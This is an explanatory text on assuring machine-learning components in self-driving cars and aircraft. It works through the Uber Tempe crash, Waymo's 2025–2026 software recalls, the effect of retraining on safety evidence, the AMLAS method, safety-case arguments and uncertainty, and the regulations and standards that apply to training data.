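Concern about false alarms also affected the design of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 24 metres.

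The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily approaching the car's lane. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing emergency manoeuvres.

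The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its drivers.

A check for unfamiliar images might not have helped, since a person with a bicycle is a common sight. The false assumption was about where people walk. A monitor could have tested it by looking for signs that it was false, such as an object that changes class several times in a few seconds or keeps departing from its predicted path.

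### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a long-standing software feature that keeps the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and to a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, released on 20 August 2025. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus, so the car moved on.

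Waymo identified the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. A correction reached all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 police citations.

Waymo has since recalled its software for several other faults. The table also includes two recalls from November 2026, with details from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (2026).

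| Recall | What happened | Did the software recognise the situation? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Cars stopped, then passed the bus | Yes, but it gave the wrong priority to moving out of the way |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | A car slowed for the water but did not stop | Yes |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | Cars passed ramp-closure signs or drove between cones | Not always; in some cases it may have given priority to avoiding other hazards |
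| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes 11 times | No, in at least eight cases |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | A car stopped for an officer, then drove on and collided with another vehicle when passing traffic hid him | Yes, but it did not retain the instruction |

Three of the five faults arose after the software had recognised the situation. They were faults in planning or specification, and more training images of buses or floods would probably not have prevented them. Failures to recognise closed lanes could come from gaps in the training data, from maps or sensors, or from how the software combines signs and cones. The filings on buses, floods and construction zones do not mention training data, so we can't tell from them whether it contributed.

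Construction zones also show how hard it is to confirm that a remedy works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, after which Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars entered active construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway service, updated the software in June and resumed service. After eight more entries into closed lanes, Waymo narrowed the operating scope on 6 November, but three more followed on 9 November. Two days later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. None of these last 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

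School buses remained a problem after the software correction. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on a case in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Asking a person is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the safety argument must then account for that person's error rate.

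In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, noting that most incidents happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. The known fault lasted about eight weeks before the correction was complete, and close to a year passed afterwards, so more incidents could have happened after the correction even if the rate had fallen. Waymo's period without citations includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The regulator needs the number of violations per bus encounter before and after the correction.

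### What crash rates add

Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This matches the 92% reduction that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They compared the crashes Waymo must report with human crash rates from police records in the same cities, and adjusted for crashes not reported to the police.

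Such a comparison depends on that adjustment and on whether the human drivers faced similar streets and traffic. Waymo's employees also chose the benchmark. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), an independent report in the Los Angeles Times, finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. A falling rate does not by itself show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

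Even a sound comparison is consistent with the recalls, because an average over many streets and software versions can show a large benefit while one version has a serious fault in a rare situation. The 11 entries into closed lanes do not count towards a crash rate because no one was hurt, but each could have killed a road worker. The published comparison also ends before Waymo launched its freeway service.

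Waymo also uses a human benchmark for single crashes. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, whereas a fully attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit the child at 14 mph. The comparison starts with both driving at 17 mph, so it can support a claim about reaction time but not about the choice of speed. A careful person might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave there.

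### Drift, updates and old evidence

Conditions can also change gradually, without any single input looking unfamiliar. Suppose 20% of the encounters in a braking system's test data happen at night, but the fleet starts serving bars and the share rises to 30%. Engineers can detect this drift by comparing proportions over many encounters. With 1,000 independent encounters, the standard error of a 20% share is 1.3 percentage points, so a 10-point rise would be obvious. Engineers also have to check a random sample of decisions, because some changes don't show up in the inputs. For example, if a city changes the meaning of a road marking, the correct action changes even though the images look the same.

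Retraining can correct for drift, but it creates a new component. The consequences for the earlier evidence follow from the assumptions behind each method:

| Evidence | After retraining a detector |
|---|---|
| ODD and estimated frequencies | Still valid if the use and the environment are unchanged |
| Proof about the network's outputs | No longer valid; run the verifier again |
| Proof that the controller tolerates a certain perception error | Still valid; check that the new detector stays within the limit |
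| Conformal error limit | No longer valid; calculate new scores on data absent from training |
| Failure rate from testing | Applies only to the old version |
| Proof about a safety filter | Still valid if the filter's own inputs and error limits are unaffected |
| Unfamiliarity score based on inner layers | No longer valid; recalculate and recalibrate it |

The school-bus fault shows that an update can also invalidate evidence about parts that nobody changed. The feature for priority vehicles caused no known problem of this kind while the old predictions rarely indicated that a waiting car was in a bus's way. Its safety depended on the unstated assumption that such predictions would stay rare. Engineers could have monitored this by counting how often the software concluded that the car was in the way of a bus with flashing lights. A jump in that count after the August release might have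 revealed the fault before the first violation.

Developers do not have to discard all test results from the old version. If the new version fails in an encounter, either the old one would have failed too, or the two versions behave differently. Therefore

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(versions differ).

Suppose the old version handles 3,000 encounters without failure, so the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The team then replays another 3,000 recorded encounters through both versions and finds no difference in behaviour, which gives the same limit, with the same confidence, on how often the versions differ. The new version's failure rate is then at most 2 in 1,000 with at least 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%. If the versions differ in some encounters, engineers can focus their review on those.

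A replay is reliable only until the updated software makes a different decision from the one in the recording, because a car that brakes earlier would have recorded different images from then on. It also provides little evidence about situations that are rare in the recordings, such as stopped school buses. Releasing the update to a few cars first limits exposure to any new faults and lets engineers compare both versions on the same streets in the same weeks. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a later improvement or failure. This is harder with Waymo's school-bus correction, which came with other changes to behaviour around buses.

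Monitoring also affects the next training set. If cars record only when an alarm goes off, for instance, the new data omit mistakes on familiar inputs. Restrictions also leave gaps in the data. Cars that avoid flood-prone roads no longer record how they would behave there, and engineers need that evidence to lift the restriction. Waymo plans to continue testing on California's freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but like any safety drivers, they will sometimes take over early and cut a recording short.

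## Writing and judging the safety case

The requirements, data records, test results, proofs and monitoring plans become parts of the safety case, which engineers usually arrange as a tree. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and every branch ends in evidence such as a test report. Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. An assumption with its own symbol is easier to find and challenge than one in the middle of a long report.

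### The six stages of AMLAS

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. Each of AMLAS's six stages has a template for part of the argument, which developers fill in with details of their own system.

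In the first stage, engineers describe the component's task and surroundings and set safety requirements that would apply whatever technology it used. The stop-sign detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

The second stage turns these into requirements on the model. In the example, the model must achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90, regardless of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction or damage to the sign. This measure combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors, so two detectors can both score 0.90 even if one misses more signs than the other. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that a model with this score also meets the three original requirements.

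The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevance is close to representativeness. Completeness means covering every viable combination of the six conditions, up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 in total. Balance in the example means having equal numbers of each road sign, which is better for training than for estimating a failure rate.

In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their decisions and choose one model using an internal test set. The fifth stage tests the chosen model on separate verification data that the developers have not seen. These data are chosen to include many difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. They are good for finding faults, but they too need weighting before they can be used to estimate the failure rate.

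In the last stage, engineers put the model into the machine. They list what they have assumed about the hardware, software and inputs, repeat the verification on the actual computer, and plan how to monitor the assumptions. They also watch for hazards that the first stage missed. When a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into use, its team found that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so they had to revisit their hazard analysis.

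AMLAS covers only learned components, mainly those trained on labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues say developers must combine it with guidance for the whole system. They also leave open how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective.

### A compact argument for the braking detector

The argument below uses the earlier illustrative figures for emergency braking.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
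|---|---|---|
| Top claim: within its domain, the car has at most one collision from a missed pedestrian in 10 million hours | The four claims below | The system operates only within that domain |
| Requirement: missing at most 1 encounter in 100,000 is good enough | Hazard analysis and traffic observations | A pedestrian is in the car's path at most once per 100 hours |
| Data: the test encounters follow the distribution of encounters in the domain | The record of random selection, and comparisons with independent traffic and weather data | The roads, seasons and cars sampled match those in service, and no recording rule excluded any kind of encounter |
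| Verification: the detector misses at most 1 encounter in 100,000, with 95% confidence | 300,000 encounters without a miss, using the version installed in the car | The encounters are independent, the labels are correct, and nobody used these data to develop the detector |
| Monitoring: somebody notices when an assumption fails and restricts the system in time | Tests of the alarms, random checks of decisions and a rehearsed procedure | The failure affects something that the car or its operator measures |

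The table shows how a false assumption affects the rest of the argument. In a town where pedestrians step out more often than assumed, the verification claim can still be true while the top claim is false. If a recording rule excluded pedestrians whom the old detector missed, the test report is still accurate, but it does not support the verification claim.

The argument covers only missed pedestrians. Ghost braking needs a separate branch, and adding a backup radar would require a further claim about how often the radar and camera fail together.

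### Uncertainty in the argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. In practice, this means not knowing how far the estimated failure rate is from the real one.

They look for it in three places, following earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues. The context may be wrong, for instance because the operating domain omits a condition. The evidence may be unreliable. Or the inference may be weak, so that the evidence is sound but doesn't establish the claim. They then grade the uncertainty on a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow:

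| Level | What is uncertain | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | Which pedestrians happen to appear during the test |
| 2 | The probability of the claim, given the evidence | Whether the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000 after a clean test |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the test encounters resemble those in service |
| 4 | Whether engineers understand what produces the outcomes | Whether they know what makes a pedestrian hard to detect |

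A larger test reduces uncertainty at the first two levels, where engineers can calculate it, but may not reduce it at the other two, where they rely increasingly on judgement.

For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd find level 4 uncertainty in the definition of a pedestrian. Their remedies include restricting the environment and requiring the detector to report every obstacle, human or not, so that the safety claim no longer depends on the definition. (Reporting every obstacle could increase ghost braking, so the engineers would have to check that branch again.) They find a similar problem with monitors for unfamiliar inputs, because engineers who can't define the familiar inputs precisely can't define the unfamiliar ones either, and the unfamiliar ones are too rare to provide much test evidence.

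Some researchers give each claim a confidence value and combine the values mathematically. Burton and Herd object that the values are uncertain and partly subjective. Multiplying the values is also correct only if the claims are independent, as with the monitors for a proof's assumptions. In the braking example, one overlooked condition could invalidate the data, verification and monitoring claims at once.

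The product also depends on how the author divides the argument. Replacing one claim at 95% with three narrower ones at 95% each reduces the product to 86%, although the evidence hasn't changed.

It is more informative to ask how likely one claim is to be true if another is false. Suppose an assessor gives the data claim an 80% chance of being true and, if it is true, gives the detector a 95% chance of meeting its requirement. If the data claim is false, the test provides little evidence, and the detector's chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall probability is then between 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% and 76% + 20% = 96%. Even a perfect test result can't raise the lower figure above 80%. The team should then spend its money on checking where the data came from, because more encounters from the same source would add very little evidence.

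### What an assessor should ask

These questions start with the ones that can undermine the most evidence.

1. Who chose the target distribution, and when? A developer who chooses it after the test can improve the result without changing the detector, for example by assuming less low sun. The National Academies propose benchmarks in which a component must keep its risk below a limit for a whole range of distributions. If low sun could account for 5% to 20% of encounters, the earlier detector's miss rate could reach 13.6%. The developers then have to defend a range, which is easier than defending a single figure.

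2. Which parameters did the developers leave out? An assessor should see the parameters they considered and rejected, with the reasons. The stop-sign example varies six conditions, but these don't include dirt on the lens or the car's speed, which can blur the image. Developers can check a claim that a parameter has no effect by varying it and testing the detector again.

3. Has anyone used the test data before? If verification reveals failures in fog, developers may collect more fog images and retrain. The old verification data have then influenced the new model, so a strict assessor would ask for fresh data, which for the braking detector means another 300,000 encounters.

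4. What would show that the data claim is false? "The data are representative" has to become a prediction that records from service could contradict, such as a stated share of encounters at night. If the developers can't name any observation that would count against the claim, it adds nothing to the argument.

5. What happens if it is false? The safety case should say which other claims fail and who has the authority to restrict the service. It should also say how quickly they would find out. A hundred cars driving day and night have about one encounter an hour between them, so checking the share at night on 1,000 encounters would take six weeks. The share of driving done at night is available within days and could give an earlier warning.

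### What authorities and standards ask about data

The broadest legal requirement in the European Union is Article 10 of the AI Act. Data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Developers must also document how they collected and prepared the data, and look for gaps. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component of a regulated product.

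Article 10 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. They fall under their own safety legislation, which has to take the Act's requirements into account. Separate rules also cover machinery, including industrial robots, so robot makers need to check those too.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on the first proposal by September 2026.

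EASA (2026) has also released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI. Issue 02, published in 2024, contains the numerical data checks described earlier. The proposed version also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

The aviation industry is writing its own process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Fateh Kaakai, whose classification of data relative to a domain was discussed earlier, co-chairs WG-114.

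ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault in the software or hardware. UL 4600 calls for developers of automated vehicles to write a safety case and lists the topics the case must address.

| Document | What it asks about data | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, with documented collection and preparation | In law; duties for embedded safety components start on 2 August 2028 |
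| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Specified levels of completeness, representativeness and independence, with checks | Published guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | The same framework, extended to more techniques and more automation | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Specifications that answer the AI Act's requirements | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
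| ED-324/ARP6983 | A development and assurance process for machine learning | Draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for datasets, with checks throughout their use | Published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Arguments and evidence that the data are adequate | Published; voluntary |

Article 10, UL 4600 and EASA's published guidance all leave developers to decide how representative their data must be. A regulator could hardly set one figure for every system, because the tolerable mismatch depends on how much the component's failure rate varies between conditions. But two developers can then comply with the same text and have very different evidence, so a lot depends on the assessor.

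### Has an authority certified a learned function in the cockpit?

The leading candidate has been PilotEye, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne. It uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes it as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems and says it alerts pilots to hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes.

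The expected approval date has slipped several times. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that Daedalean anticipated approval by early 2025. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had completed two of four audits, and that approval was expected at the end of that year. EASA's AI programme manager later said that a traffic-detection system could be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

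Dubois suggested in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system warning of runway overruns might be the first to be certified. None of these reports records an approval, and it is unclear whether either authority has granted one since.

Certifying PilotEye would set only a limited precedent, because its developers are aiming for level C, the middle level of criticality, and the pilot keeps every other means of seeing traffic.

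### Can a safety case support the highest levels?

A failure at level A, the highest level, could be catastrophic. Sceptics start from Butler and Finelli's result that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the required failure rates. A safety case would therefore also need proofs and judgement, and for camera-based functions both depend on assumptions about images that nobody can fully check.

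Much of the National Academies' 2025 report supports the sceptics, although the Academies do not rule directly on level A. They find that using machine learning safely in physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline" and that methods for evaluating complete systems are largely undeveloped. They describe verification as orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and consider it infeasible to extend existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models.

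The report's assessment of verification cites the 2023 edition of the competition described earlier, and the competition has since moved to larger networks. The report's other objection, that simple changes to pixels often can't describe a change in the weather, is less dated.

People who think a safety case for a learned component is possible usually narrow the component's task or change the system around it. A small network that replaces a table of numbers has a specification and few inputs, so verifiers can often prove or disprove every property they are given. They did this for the ACAS Xu networks and found counterexamples to some of the properties. Burton and Herd likewise expect convincing arguments to depend on limiting the complexity of the environment.

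The alternative is to assign the critical requirement to a conventional backup or safety filter. A level A function might then contain a learned component, but the safety argument would depend mainly on the conventional part. The National Academies warn that such safeguards may not fully compensate for a model that degrades or fails to recognise something. This is a particular concern if the filter relies on the same camera network. Current evidence therefore gives some support for assuring a system to the highest levels if it stays safe when its learned part fails, but very little if a camera-based network must prevent a catastrophe by itself.

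### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. A frequent example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was already safe had undermined the work.

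The stop-sign example in AMLAS contains a small gap of this kind. Its images come from Germany, but the car is meant for British roads. The developers remove images of signs that Britain doesn't use, which meets the data requirement as written. But Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so many of the remaining signs are probably on the wrong side of the image. Someone trying to refute the argument would be more likely to ask where the signs stand than someone trying to complete it, who could easily stop at the written requirement.

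Defenders of safety cases have changed the method in response to such criticism. Hawkins and colleagues add a separate confidence argument, in which developers list the remaining doubts about each step and explain why they are acceptable. Others measure confidence by how many specific reasons for doubt the engineers have ruled out. AMLAS calls for verification data gathered with an "adversarial mindset". Defenders can also point out that a team filling in a checklist may be just as biased, and that a checklist gives critics no explicit reasoning to challenge.

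These changes help only if somebody has the time, access and independence to look for faults. There is also little evidence of how well they work. Paterson and colleagues cite applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, which show that teams can use AMLAS, but they are still evaluating how effective it is. A direct test would be to plant known flaws in several safety cases and count how many the assessors find.
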